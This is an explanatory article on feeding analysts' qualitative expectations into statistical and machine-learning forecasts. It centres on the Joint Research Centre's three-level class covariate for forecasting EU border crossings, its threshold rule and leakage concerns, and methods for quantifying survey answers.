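# Using analysts' qualitative expectations as an input to machine-learning forecasts

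## Where expert judgement can enter a statistical forecast

A statistical forecast is a prediction that a model calculates from recorded data. People who rely on such forecasts, for example to order a company's stock or plan a government's budget, can usually also consult experts, who may have heard of something that is not in the data yet. Most research on combining expert judgement with statistical forecasts dates from the mid-1980s onwards. One approach is to ask the experts for a rough class, such as "stable" or "unstable", instead of a number, and give that class to the model as an input.

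A statistical forecast starts from a time series, a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as the number of people whom border guards stop each month. A forecasting model is a rule for estimating future values of the series from its past values and often some other information. Exponential smoothing, a very simple rule that is standard in business, sets the next forecast to α times the latest value plus (1 − α) times the previous forecast, where α is a number between 0 and 1. A neural network is a rule with many more adjustable numbers. Fitting or training either kind of model means searching for the settings that would have reproduced the past values most closely. Most models also give a range around the central estimate, and its width usually depends on how large the model's errors were on past data.

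### Covariates

Anything a model takes in besides the past values of the series itself is a covariate. A model of electricity demand might use the temperature and the month:

demand = b₀ + b₁ × temperature + b₂ × (1 in January, otherwise 0) + error

Fitting the model to old data gives the three coefficients, but a forecast for next January also needs that month's values of both covariates. The calendar is known in advance, while someone has to predict the temperature. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook chapter, therefore distinguishes two kinds of forecast. An ex-ante forecast uses only what was available when it was made, including predicted temperatures, while an ex-post forecast uses the temperatures that occurred. Comparing them helps to separate errors due to poor temperature predictions from errors due to the model.

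*Timestral* (2026), a report on a family of pretrained forecasting models from the French company Mistral, separates past-only covariates, which stop at the present, from known-future covariates, for which the user supplies values over the whole forecast period. These values can be estimates. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (2026) points out that a forecasting pipeline may estimate the future covariates and feed the results to the main model. Forecasters of electricity demand do something similar when they run temperature scenarios through a demand model.

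### Why a model misses a shift

At an invented border, guards count 100, 95, 105, 100, 110, 90, 100, 105, 95, 90, 110 and 100 crossings over the twelve months of one year. The mean is 100, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 7. Almost any sensible model will forecast about 100 crossings a month for the next year, or 1,200 in all, with a monthly range of perhaps 87 to 113. In January of that next year, a neighbouring state stops policing its coast. The monthly count jumps to 300 and stays there, for a total of 3,600 crossings that year.

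No amount of tuning could have helped the model predict the change from those twelve numbers, because they would have been the same whether or not the neighbour was about to change its policy. Forecasters use the term "regime shift" for a lasting change in the level or behaviour of a series that its past values did not signal.

A model eventually catches up with a jump in the data. After the first month at 300, exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 would raise the forecast from 100 to 200, then to 250 and 275 over the next two months. That is little help to someone who had to plan the year in December. Slow statistics add to the delay, because if the counts are published three months late, the January jump first appears in the data in April.

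An analyst who had been following the neighbour's politics might have expected trouble in December. That expectation is private information, meaning anything with predictive value that the expert knows and the model does not use. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting*, say that human judgement can be extremely valuable in this situation, where a disruption has made the model's constant parameters obsolete and people can draw on information from outside the model. But the analyst will not necessarily forecast well. De Baets and Harvey (2023), in *Incorporating external factors into time series forecasts*, regard series disturbed by outside events as difficult for both statistical models and human forecasters. The analyst in the example might say with some confidence that crossings will rise a lot, but would find it harder to arrive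 at the figure of 300.

### The Joint Research Centre's forecasts

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service, faces this problem in forecasting illegal border crossings into the European Union. *Supporting Migration Policies with Forecasts* (Bosco, Minora and colleagues, 2025) describes its model, which gives a minimum and a maximum for the coming twelve months on each of five routes: the Central, Eastern and Western Mediterranean, the West African and the Western Balkan. The model is meant partly to help the Commission meet EU rules adopted in May 2024, which require it to publish a migration report by 15 October each year with a projection for the year ahead. That report informs decisions on which member states are under migratory pressure and how much help the others should offer. The data are monthly detections from Frontex, the EU's border agency,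 and they arrive two to three months late, so a twelve-month forecast may have to reach fifteen months past the last known figure. Shifts can also be far larger than the one in the invented example. Since 2020, detections on the West African route have run at up to a hundred times their earlier level. The team's previous model forecast six months ahead using past crossings and selected published "drivers" of migration, but its developers struggled to find drivers that gave a meaningful and timely signal. The new model keeps the year and the month and adds a class covariate with three values, 0, 0.5 and 1, for low, intermediate and high levels of crossings. The recorded count determines the class for past months, and the team sets it for future months from what experienced analysts expect.

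Expert judgement can change the finished forecast, serve as a second forecast alongside it, shape the assumptions from which a Bayesian model starts, or join the model's inputs. Other classifications exist. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, reviewed 47 empirical studies and sorted the procedures into five kinds. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) lists voluntary adjustment, mechanical combination and forecasting support systems. Sorting methods by where judgement enters is more useful here because the place determines what the expert has to supply and who decides how much it counts. In every case, Armstrong and Collopy's conditions are the same. The past data must have some relevance to the future, and the experts must be reasonably unbiased and able to add something that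 is not in the data.

### Adjusting the finished forecast

The model first produces a base forecast, which includes no judgemental input, and an expert then changes it. On the invented border, the base forecast is 100 a month, and an analyst who expects trouble might add 150 and publish 250. Forecasters call the 150 a judgemental adjustment.

Adjusting the statistical forecast after the model has produced it is by far the most common method. Armstrong and Collopy cite a survey of forecasters at 96 US corporations in which about 45% said they always adjusted their statistical forecasts and only 9% said they never did. Adjustment needs no special software and works with any model. But the expert has to give a precise quantity, in crossings per month, and may only have a sense of direction. The expert also has to know what the base forecast already contains. If crossings had begun to rise in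 November and the model had picked that up, an analyst who raised the forecast because of the November reports would count the same rise twice.

Whoever adjusts the forecast also decides how much weight the adjustment gets. Here it gets full weight, so all 150 extra crossings go into the published figure. Sometimes a committee decides, as in an example from OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, part of an online forecasting textbook. Tourism Australia's forecasting unit produced model-based forecasts, which a technical committee and then a panel of industry and government experts adjusted, each by consensus. The textbook advises adjusting sparingly, and only to account for important information that the model lacks. According to the textbook, people ignore this advice because adjusting a forecast makes it feel like their own.

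Interests can also bias experts' adjustments. When researchers asked 269 members of the International Institute of Forecasters whether company forecasts are too often modified for political reasons, the average answer was 5.4 on a scale where 7 meant strong agreement. A forecast that helps decide which governments receive support and which provide it seems likely to face the same pressure. Armstrong and Collopy suggest, as one safeguard, having experts decide on their adjustments before they see the base forecast, though the two knew of no test of the idea.

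### Averaging two forecasts

Here the expert makes a complete forecast of their own, and a formula merges it with the model's:

final forecast = w × expert's forecast + (1 − w) × base forecast

If the analyst forecasts 300, the model forecasts 100 and the weight w is one half, the combined forecast is 200. It is off by 100 whether the shift happens and the outcome is 300, or it doesn't and the outcome is 100. Using only the analyst's forecast or only the model's would risk an error of 200. Averaging avoids that larger error, but the combined forecast matches neither outcome.

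Making a full forecast takes the expert more work than adjusting a statistical one, since it includes the ordinary seasonal pattern, which the model probably handles better. The expert is also deliberately given no control over the weight. Armstrong and Collopy describe an experiment in which people made a forecast, saw a statistical one and then combined the two. The participants gave too much weight to their own forecasts, even after the experimenters had told them how inaccurate these were. In Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, Nigel Harvey advises averaging the two forecasts instead of using judgement to combine them. Armstrong and Collopy likewise treat equal weights as the benchmark, but they accept other weights if someone sets them in advance, records them, and bases them on research and not on the views of the experts involved.

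A fixed weight works badly when regimes shift, though, because the analyst may have nothing to add to the model in a quiet year but provides most of the useful information in the year of a shift. Armstrong and Collopy allow more weight for judgement after a large recent disruption whose causes the experts know, but someone must first judge that such a disruption has occurred.

### Starting from a prior belief

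A Bayesian model begins with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The model then updates the prior using the data. An expert can supply the prior, but has to give both a best guess and how certain they are of it.

The weight comes out of the arithmetic. Suppose the model assumes that crossings vary around one constant level. If the expert's guess for that level is m with standard deviation τ, and the data are n observations with mean ȳ and standard deviation σ, the updated estimate is

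(m/τ² + n × ȳ/σ²) ÷ (1/τ² + n/σ²)

This is a weighted average that gives more weight to more precise sources. With the invented series and an analyst's estimate of 300, give or take 50, the formula returns 100.3. The twelve steady months almost completely outweigh the analyst's estimate because the model treats the old and new levels as the same.

The prior matters only if it concerns something that past data leave open, such as whether a shift is coming. If the analyst puts a 40% chance on a move to 300, and the forecast is otherwise 100, the average forecast becomes 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 300 = 180. The full forecast shows two separate clusters of likely values, which represents the uncertainty more honestly than any single number. This approach also demands the most of experts, because they have to state probabilities. Fildes and colleagues note that people tend to give ranges that are too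 narrow, and since the formula gives a narrow prior a large weight, overconfident experts have more influence on the forecast.

In a 2010 study that Bosco and colleagues single out, Bijak and Wiśniowski used expert knowledge to help make Bayesian forecasts of immigration to several European countries. According to Bosco and colleagues, they found that expert knowledge matters, but that migration is barely predictable and forecasts with very long horizons are useless.

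Pretrained forecasting models also have priors, but these come from the series in the training data. According to *Timestral*, training data with too much unpredictable variation make a model's forecast ranges too wide even for regular series, while data with too little make the model overconfident. Analysts can influence this prior only by helping to choose the training data.

### Giving the model an input

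The last option is to turn the judgement into a covariate and let the model work out what it is worth. The invented series needs a longer history for this, because a model can't learn what "high" means from twelve low months. Say that the record also includes an earlier six-month episode with around 280 crossings a month. Label those months 1 and the ordinary ones 0, and fit

crossings = b₀ + b₁ × class + error

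The fit gives b₀ = 100 and b₁ = 180. If the analyst expects a high year, the forecaster sets the future class to 1 and the model returns 280. The analyst doesn't have to supply a figure. The true value was 300, so the error is 20, compared with 200 for the base forecast of 100.

Baecke, De Baets and Vanderheyden (2017), in *Investigating the added value of integrating human judgement into statistical demand forecasting*, included expert judgement in a statistical model in two ways. Using weekly forecasts from an international publishing company, they built one model in which the experts' predictions restricted the forecast and another in which those predictions were a variable like any other. The second model estimates from the data how much weight to give the experts' predictions. Armstrong and Collopy preferred judgement as an input over judgement as a separate forecast, and ranked revisions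 of a finished forecast last. However, they mostly had other inputs in mind, such as an expert's view of which causes drive a series and in which direction, so their ranking supports the class covariate only indirectly.

The weight that expert judgement gets in a model depends on the data the model was trained on. A company that has kept its experts' old predictions can train a model on them, and experts who were often wrong will get a small coefficient. The JRC model is instead trained on outcome-derived classes, which are never wrong because they are computed from the counts that Frontex recorded. The analyst-assigned class for a future month then takes the same place in the model and gets the same weight, although it is a prediction and could be wrong.

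The class enters the model as a covariate in the same way as the month, but it is at best as reliable as a temperature forecast. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (2026) tested how such unreliability affects the accuracy of electricity load forecasts by adding growing amounts of random noise to the future covariates. Errors grew with the noise. A fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, a pretrained model, did best when the future covariates were exact or only slightly noisy, but TimesNet, an older neural network, overtook it as the noise increased.

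## Dividing past values into classes

A model can learn how many crossings a class corresponds to only if every month in its training data has a class. Assigning classes was easy for the invented border, because the six months with around 280 crossings were clearly different from the rest. The Frontex record goes back to January 2009 and covers five routes with very different patterns, so the JRC team needs a rule that turns any past count into a class.

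### The rule

For each route and each calendar month, Bosco and colleagues take the historical counts, for example every July on record, and calculate their standard deviation, s. The outcome-derived class for a count x from that calendar month is then

- 0 if x is below s,
- 0.5 if x is at least s but below 2s,
- 1 if x is 2s or more.

Take a second invented route, whose ten July counts, sorted by size, are 50, 100, 100, 200, 250, 300, 400, 600, 900 and 1,100. Their standard deviation is 358, so the thresholds are 358 and 716. The six lowest counts get class 0, the next two get 0.5 and the top two get 1. The January counts on the same route are exactly a tenth as large, which makes the January thresholds 36 and 72. A few months from the two lists come out like this:

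| Month | Count | s | 2s | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A January | 40 | 36 | 72 | 0.5 |
| A January | 90 | 36 | 72 | 1 |
| A July | 250 | 358 | 716 | 0 |
| A July | 600 | 358 | 716 | 0.5 |
| A July | 900 | 358 | 716 | 1 |

A January with 90 crossings is in the highest class, while a July with 250 is in the lowest.

The paper's supplement names the classes "stable", "moderately unstable" and "unstable", but the rule measures only the level of the counts, not their volatility. If the quiet border of the previous section had kept to its pattern for ten years, each calendar month would have a mean of about 100 and an s of about 7. Every count would be far above 2s, so this quiet route would be classed as "unstable" in every month. The rule makes sense only for counts that are usually small and occasionally very large, which is roughly true of illegal border crossings.

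### Why the thresholds start from zero

A more familiar rule would class a month as low if its count were more than one standard deviation below the mean, and high if it were more than one above. The invented July counts have a mean of 400, and a low July would need fewer than 42 crossings, but no July had that few.

Bosco and colleagues expected this problem because their counts approximately follow an exponential distribution, in which small values are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer. If the mean is m, the probability that a value exceeds x is

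P(X > x) = e^(−x/m)

and the standard deviation s is also equal to m. The point one standard deviation below the mean is therefore zero. No count can be negative, so the low class would always be empty.

With thresholds at s and 2s, measured from zero, the shares are

- class 0: 1 − e⁻¹ = 0.632
- class 0.5: e⁻¹ − e⁻² = 0.233
- class 1: e⁻² = 0.135

or about 63%, 23% and 14%. They are the same for a busy route and a quiet one, as long as the distribution is exponential. The upper threshold is also the same under both rules, since m + s = 2s. Measuring from zero only moves the lower threshold, from zero up to the mean.

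Real counts are not exactly exponential, and the supplement measures the difference by the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation, which is 1 for an exponential distribution. Where the ratio is below 1, as it is in most months on three of the five routes, the familiar rule would put its lower threshold below zero. Where the ratio is well above 1, the JRC rule begins to class ordinary months as high. For March on the Western Mediterranean route, the ratio is 2.06, and only two of the 15 Marches on record are in class 0, with six in the middle class and seven in the highest. The supplement associates high ratios with "more frequent peaks and instability", but a high ratio means counts vary little compared with their average.

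### How many examples each class gets

The supplement gives the share of months in each class. The table below adds the number of months in parentheses, and its last column shows how large the highest class would be if a single pair of thresholds applied all year.

| Route | Class 0 | Class 0.5 | Class 1 | Class 1, whole-year thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 63% | 23% | 14% | 14% |
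| Central Mediterranean | 58.8% (107) | 18.7% (34) | 22.5% (41) | 15.4% (28) |
| Western Mediterranean | 56.0% (102) | 28.0% (51) | 15.9% (29) | 8.2% (15) |
| West African | 78.6% (143) | 11.0% (20) | 10.4% (19) | 6.0% (11) |
| Western Balkan | 84.1% (153) | 4.9% (9) | 11.0% (20) | 3.3% (6) |
| Eastern Mediterranean | 88.8% (150) | 3.6% (6) | 7.7% (13) | 4.7% (8) |

The Central Mediterranean comes fairly close to the theory. The Eastern Mediterranean doesn't, probably because of one very large peak. If a calendar month has n counts, one of them a peak of size M and the others close to zero, the standard deviation s is about M/√n. With 14 years of data, s is 27% of the peak and 2s is 53%, so any month below about a quarter of the peak is in class 0, even if it was several times busier than usual. In this extreme case the ratio of mean to standard deviation would be 0.27. In the Eastern Mediterranean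 the ratio isn't much higher, at 0.37 to 0.43 from September to January.

The middle class has only six examples on the Eastern Mediterranean, all from February to May, which is very few for a neural network to learn from. If an analyst expects a "moderately unstable" October, the network has no past example of one and has to estimate a value from other months and other classes. The highest class, class 1, has 13 examples, two in April and one in each other calendar month, as would happen if they came from a single long episode. If so, the network is learning class 1 from little more than one event, most likely the migration crisis of 2015–16, and cannot separate what is typical of a high year from what was peculiar to that one.

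Separate thresholds for each calendar month help with this. Bosco and colleagues prefer them because they identify high months that whole-year thresholds would label as low. The effect is largest on the Western Balkan route, where the highest class grows from 6 months to 20. On the invented route, pooling the Januaries and Julys gives an s of 309. Every January would then be in class 0, including the one with 110 crossings, and the class would partly repeat information the model already has from the calendar. With monthly thresholds, the class describes how busy a month was for the time of year.

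The drawback is that each s is now estimated from only 14 to 16 counts. For n independent values from an exponential distribution, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation is roughly √(2/n) of its true size, or about 37% with 15 values and 10% with 182. Bosco and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each route and month to see how much the class shares could vary by chance, and found the uncertainty noticeable.

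A new record high also changes the labels of old months. If the invented route had an eleventh July with 3,000 crossings, s would rise from 358 to 854. The Julys with 400 and 600 crossings would drop to class 0, those with 900 and 1,100 would drop to 0.5, and only the new July would be in class 1. An analyst who remembers 1,100 as a crisis might still call that level high after its class has dropped to 0.5.

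### Other ways to label the past

Dividing the values at quantiles would guarantee enough examples in every class. *Seasonal forecast calibration*, from the Met Office, the British weather service, describes a system with three categories: below, near and above normal. The Met Office sets these for each location from hindcasts, which are its current model's forecasts for past years. Dividing the Eastern Mediterranean months into equal thirds would put about 56 in each class. But the highest class would start at an unremarkable level, only 1.1 times the mean in an exponential distribution, and would combine slightly busy months with record ones. An analyst's answer of "high" would therefore give the model much less information.

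Clustering finds groups in the data instead of fixing their sizes. *Head/tail Breaks* (Jiang, 2012) describes Jenks' natural breaks, a version mapmakers use, which moves values between classes until the variance within each class is as small as possible. K-means clustering has the same aim and, on the ten invented July counts, produces the same three groups as the JRC rule.

Another option is to replace the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the values from their median, which a single peak can't inflate. For the invented Julys it is 175, about half the standard deviation. With thresholds at 175 and 350, four of the ten Julys would be in the highest class, and the thresholds would be the same even if the 1,100 had been 11,000. That makes the labels steadier, but it puts busy and extraordinary years together in the highest class.

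Bosco and colleagues tried the median absolute deviation, k-means and a related clustering method, but kept the standard deviation because it "proved to be effective across all routes". They give no accuracy figures for the alternatives, so it is unclear how much better the standard deviation performed.

Jiang's own method, designed for maps of skewed data such as city sizes, might be a good candidate, although Bosco and colleagues don't list it. It divides the values at their mean, then divides those above it at their own mean, and so on while the upper part remains skewed. Of 5,242 US cities, 744 were larger than the mean of 54,353 people, and 121 of those were larger than the second mean of 268,370. In an exponential distribution, the values above the mean m have a mean of 2m, so Jiang's first two thresholds are s and 2s, the same as the JRC's. The two sets of thresholds differ when one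 peak dominates. For October on the Eastern Mediterranean, the mean is only 0.375 times s, so Jiang's lower threshold would be well below the JRC's and might leave fewer gaps in the middle class.

These rules all classify the level of the series, but classes could also describe its direction. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) cites a model for Ethiopia that predicts whether an area's position on a standard food-insecurity scale will deteriorate, improve or stay the same. Analysts may find direction easier to judge, since "crossings will rise" is a natural expectation. But a class of change needs a starting level, and in the JRC's case the latest figure is two to three months old. Direction classes also describe a regime shift poorly. The quiet border jumped from 100 to 300 in January and stayed there, so January would be a "rise" and every later month "no change",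 the same class as the months before the jump.

The most direct alternative is to train the model on what analysts said at the time. This requires an archive, which some fields have. For example, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network publishes experts' projections for the next period along with its current food-security ratings. *Fine-grained prediction of food insecurity using news streams* (2021) converted these projections into predictions of food crises. About 70% of the outbreaks the experts predicted took place, and they had predicted 66% of all the outbreaks that occurred.

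A model trained on such a record can weight the analysts' statements by how accurate they have been. On the first invented border, the straight-line model predicted 100 crossings for an ordinary month and 180 more for a high one. Suppose the analysts' old statements were available, and 70% of the months they called high were in fact high, as were 5% of the months they called ordinary. The months they called high would average 226 crossings and the months they called ordinary 109, so the model would add only 117 for a month the analysts called high.

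Weather forecasters have long had a choice between these two kinds of training. The "perfect prog" method, according to the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *Perfect prognostic*, estimates the relationship between, say, local temperature and air pressure from observations, then applies it to the air pressure a weather model predicts, as though that prediction were perfect. The other method, model output statistics, estimates the relationship from the weather model's predictions instead. The JRC's method is a form of perfect prog, with analysts in place of the weather model. Its great advantage is that it needs no archive, so it can use the whole record since 2009. Archives also go out of date. Weather services have had to re-estimate their statistics when the underlying model changed, and a team of analysts changes too as people leave and methods improve.

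### A coarse copy of the outcome

In an ordinary perfect-prog system, the predictor and the outcome are different quantities, such as air pressure and temperature. The JRC's class covariate is the number of crossings itself, grouped into three levels. It therefore gives the model the approximate outcome, and the model has to estimate the number within that level.

In the ten invented Julys, the average count is 167 in class 0, 500 in class 0.5 and 1,000 in class 1. Guessing the class average for each July would account for 92% of the variance in the counts, without any forecasting model. The classes therefore keep most of the information about how the years differ. A very good fit to the past is unsurprising once a model has this covariate, and it is no evidence that anyone can forecast crossings.

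Machine-learning researchers are suspicious of inputs like this. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents software for detecting leakage, defines target leakage as a predictor carrying direct information about the outcome definition, and lists "transformed outcome summaries" as an example. A class derived from the outcome fits that description. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects reports of various kinds of leakage affecting 329 papers in 17 fields. In one case, researchers predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs for it. In another, a study of civil war reached near-perfect accuracy using inputs that were proxies for civil war. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards, gives the similar example of predicting sepsis from antibiotics, which doctors typically prescribe after diagnosing it.

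Kapoor and Narayanan's test for leakage is whether a model would legitimately have the input when it makes a real prediction. By that standard, the JRC's operational forecasts are free of leakage, because the class for a future month comes from analysts, who have only the information available at the time.

A test on past data is different if the classes for the test months also come from the recorded counts. *Forecasting with regression* allows an ex-post forecast to use the true values of the covariates, as long as it assumes no knowledge of the series being forecast. That condition is easy to meet when forecasting electricity demand from temperature, but impossible to meet with a class derived from the outcome, because anyone who knows the true class also knows roughly how many crossings there were. Bosco and colleagues computed their test classes from the recorded counts, then averaged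 them over six months to imitate analysts' vaguer expectations. The averaged classes are less precise but still contain information about the outcome.

### Whether the test thresholds used later data

Future data can also enter the test through the thresholds, because they depend on s, and s depends on which months go into it. For a fair test of a forecast made in January 2021, s should come only from data up to that month. *REFORMS* counts a very similar step, rescaling the training and test data together, as leakage. *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), a study of alerts from systems that detect computer intrusions, avoids the problem by calculating its threshold for an extreme event from the training period alone and keeping it fixed throughout the test.

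Bosco and colleagues trained a new model for each of their 32 test periods, using only earlier months, but they don't say whether they also recalculated the thresholds each time. For four of the routes, the class shares in their supplement cover 16 Januaries, 16 Februaries and 15 of every other month, which matches a record from January 2009 to February 2024. The first test period began in February 2021, so those shares include three years of test data. The team therefore calculated at least one set of thresholds with later data, though possibly only for the supplement. However, in the paper's discussion, they attribute forecasts that were too low on the Western Balkan and West African routes to having derived the future classes from "the historical values", which suggests that they based the thresholds on past data alone.

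The difference could matter on routes that reached new records. Suppose someone uses the first ten invented Julys to forecast the eleventh, which had 3,000 crossings. Thresholds from the ten earlier years put the eleventh July in class 1, along with the Julys that had 900 and 1,100 crossings, and a straight-line model forecasts about 970. Thresholds from all eleven years put those two Julys only in class 0.5, so the same model extends its line beyond them to class 1 and forecasts 1,750 for the eleventh. That is still far too low, but the error is more than a third smaller because the thresholds already reflected the record that the model was supposed to predict.

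Recalculating the thresholds for every test period would resolve this issue and take little work. The test would still differ from a real forecast, however, because the classes for the test months would come from the counts the model is used to predict.

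## Turning what analysts say into a number

To set the classes for future months, the JRC team asks its analysts what they expect on each route. According to Bosco and colleagues, the analysts consider recent trends, new and continuing conflicts, social and economic conditions in the countries of origin and transit, and what smugglers and the authorities pursuing them are doing. They also draw on the views of bodies such as Frontex and the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service. The analysts describe their expectations in words, which someone then has to summarise and translate into a class.

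### From a conversation to a class

On the second invented route, the July thresholds are 358 and 716 crossings. Suppose last July had 300 crossings, which puts that month in class 0. In February, an analyst tells the forecasting team that the neighbouring government has halved its coastguard's budget, that smugglers are buying boats, and that crossings will "rise significantly by the summer".

The class this implies for July is unclear. A rise of a fifth from last July would bring the count to 360, just inside class 0.5, and doubling it to 600 would give the same class. Class 1 would require almost 2.4 times last July's count. The analyst also hasn't given a baseline for the rise. July on this route is usually ten times as busy as January, so crossings rise significantly by the summer every year. If the analyst meant only this seasonal rise, July belongs in class 0.

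The translator can ask the analyst or choose a value between two classes, since the model treats the class as an ordinary number. For example, Bosco and colleagues would allow a value such as 0.2 for a route where arrivals should stay low but recent trends suggest a slight destabilisation. They also allow values above 1 for a shock that might push crossings above any recorded level.

A value of 0.2 can mean two things, however. On the first invented border, where the model predicts 100 crossings plus 180 times the class, a value of 0.2 gives a forecast of 136. If the analyst means that crossings will be a little above normal, 136 is a sensible forecast. But the analyst might instead see a 20% chance of a high month with 280 crossings and an 80% chance of an ordinary month with 100. The average is again 136, but this analyst is fairly sure that the count will not be near it.

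Bosco and colleagues don't say who turns the analysts' expectations into a class. In one passage, they explain that having only three classes makes it easier for analysts to assign the correct one, which suggests that the analysts do it. In another, the modellers can raise the class above 1 to simulate a "new normal". The paper also omits how many analysts take part, what the team asks them, whether the analysts know the thresholds, and how the team settles disagreements. Two teams with the same notes from conversations with analysts could therefore produce different forecasts.

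The Commission's official projections are no easier for outsiders to follow. *The European Annual Asylum and Migration Report (2025)*, the first under the new EU rules, draws on quantitative and qualitative information from member states, EU agencies and the External Action Service, and on regular exchanges within a network that monitors migration. But the document detailing the 2026 projection is classified.

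### Words with more than one meaning

The JRC's labels could mislead an analyst, because "stable" means a low count. Someone who expects a steady 1,000 crossings every July might well call the route stable. A literal translation would put that answer in class 0, and the model would forecast a quiet month when the analyst expected a very busy one.

Putting the thresholds into the question would avoid this. The team could ask, "Do you expect fewer than 358 crossings in July, between 358 and 715, or at least 716?" Analysts would find this easier than estimating a number, and both sides would know what the answer meant. The thresholds vary by month and route, though, so the team would need 60 pairs for the five routes. Familiar examples might help, such as asking whether next July will look more like the one with 250 crossings or the one with 900.

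Large surveys have the same difficulty with words. The European Commission's consumer survey, which *A new metric of consensus for Likert scales* (2018) uses to study expectations about unemployment, offers answers from "sharply increase" through "remain constant" to "sharply decrease". Two people who expect the same increase may choose different answers. Economists have nevertheless been converting such answers into numbers since the early 1950s.

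### Quantifying "up", "same" and "down"

*Using forecasts of forecasters to forecast* (Nolte and Pohlmeier, 2006) compares the main methods on a monthly survey by the Centre for European Economic Research in Mannheim. About 330 financial experts say which way they expect share indices, exchange rates, inflation and other figures to move over the next six months. Suppose 50% of respondents answer "up", 30% "same" and 20% "down".

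The simplest summary is the balance statistic, the share answering "up" minus the share answering "down", which here is +30 percentage points. It is useful for comparing months, but it doesn't measure how large a rise respondents expect. It would also be +30 if 30% answered "up" and everyone else answered "same", even though nobody in that group expects a fall.

The regression method uses past surveys and what happened after them to fit

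change = u × (share "up") + v × (share "down") + error

If the fit gives u = 12% and v = −10%, the forecast from the survey above is 0.5 × 12% − 0.2 × 10% = 4%. The statistician Anderson proposed this version in 1952. If u and v must be equal and opposite, the forecast is the balance statistic times a constant. In a later version by Pesaran, the two coefficients depend on recent changes in the series, which makes sense if "up" means a larger rise when prices are already moving fast.

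The Carlson–Parkin method, named after two economists who refined an older idea in 1975, estimates both the average expectation and how much respondents differ. It assumes that each respondent expects a particular change and answers "up" if that change is above a threshold d, "down" if it is below −d, and "same" otherwise. It also assumes that the expected changes are normally distributed across respondents, with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

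Let A be the share answering "up" and B the share answering "down". The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ gives the point that has a given share below it. A share B of the expectations lies below −d, so −d is a = Φ⁻¹(B) standard deviations from the mean. A share 1 − A lies below d, so d is b = Φ⁻¹(1 − A) standard deviations from the mean. That gives two equations:

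−d = μ + aσ

d = μ + bσ

Subtracting the upper equation from the lower one gives 2d = (b − a)σ, and adding them gives 0 = 2μ + (a + b)σ. The solution is

σ = 2d ÷ (b − a)

μ = −d(a + b) ÷ (b − a)

If A = 50% and B = 20%, then a is −0.84 and b is 0, so the mean is d and the spread is 2d ÷ 0.84, or about 2.4d. As a check on the mean, half of the respondents expect a change above d, so the middle of the bell curve must be at d.

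The threshold d is still unknown. Nolte and Pohlmeier describe estimating it by regressing past changes on −(a + b) ÷ (b − a), calculated from the survey that preceded each change. If d is 10%, the respondents expected a rise of 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 24%.

A forecaster could turn these figures into a class. Suppose the respondents were migration analysts comparing next July with last July, which had 600 crossings. A 10% rise would mean 660 crossings, which is still in class 0.5. But a 19% rise would reach class 1, and on the fitted bell curve about 35% of the analysts expect at least that. About 2% expect fewer than 358 crossings, and the other 63% fall in between. The average class is about 0.67, an intermediate value that comes from a calculation rather than a translator's feeling that the outlook is fairly serious.

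The method depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that all respondents share the same threshold, that the threshold is the same for rises and falls, and that it doesn't change over the years. The last assumption seems doubtful for a route like the West African one, where an increase that would have been dramatic in 2019 is small by recent standards. The method also excludes respondents who answer "don't know", assuming that their uncertainty is unrelated to the answer they would otherwise have given. The assumption of a bell curve may matter less. One study that Nolte and Pohlmeier cite tried more flexible distributions on a survey of American purchasing managers and found no significant difference.

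The parameter σ measures how much respondents disagree with each other, which can be very little even when every one of them is unsure, so it is easy to misread as a measure of their uncertainty.

Sometimes the formula gives perverse results. If 60% answer "up" and 10% "down", the mean is 1.49d. If another 10% then move from "same" to "down", the mean rises to 1.86d, although the group has become more pessimistic. The bell curve has to widen to put more people below −d, and its centre then has to move up to keep 60% above d. Nolte and Pohlmeier show that this can happen whenever more than half of the respondents answer "up".

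The formula may not work with only a handful of analysts. If three of five answer "up" and two answer "same", the share answering "down" is zero, and Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. As that share approaches zero, the estimated mean approaches d and the spread approaches zero, whether one analyst or four answered "up". The method suits a monthly survey of hundreds of people with a long history. A small team that consults a few experts would do better to ask them how large a change they expect.

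### Asking for a level, a change or a correction

The JRC's class is a level, so the model can use the analyst's answer directly. But the analyst has to combine everything that affects the count, including the trend already visible in the data.

Questions about change may be easier to answer, and a little evidence from language models supports this. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) found that models predicted the direction of an update better when researchers asked for it directly than when they inferred it from the models' probabilities. But such a question needs a starting level, which the analyst in February did not specify.

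Analysts can also say how far the model's forecast should move because of information the model lacks. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, call this the private information adjustment and compare it with the usual direct forecast. On the first invented border, an analyst's direct forecast might be 250 crossings, and the private information adjustment would be +150 for the neighbour's coastguard. The algorithm takes the 150 as an input and can give it less than full weight, whereas an ordinary judgemental adjustment is added to the forecast in full.

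Ibrahim and colleagues prove that the two questions give the same result if people are perfectly consistent. An algorithm that predicts 100 crossings can subtract them from the direct forecast of 250 to recover the 150.

But people are not consistent. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016) gives the example of Sally, who is estimating what share of survey respondents prefer psychology to economics. The true answer is 55%, and Sally's guesses are right on average, but she says 55% one time and 45% another. An analyst who makes a direct forecast can make this kind of random error twice, once when working out what the past data imply and again when judging the effect of the coastguard. Asking only for the adjustment avoids the first error, and the algorithm can handle the past data.

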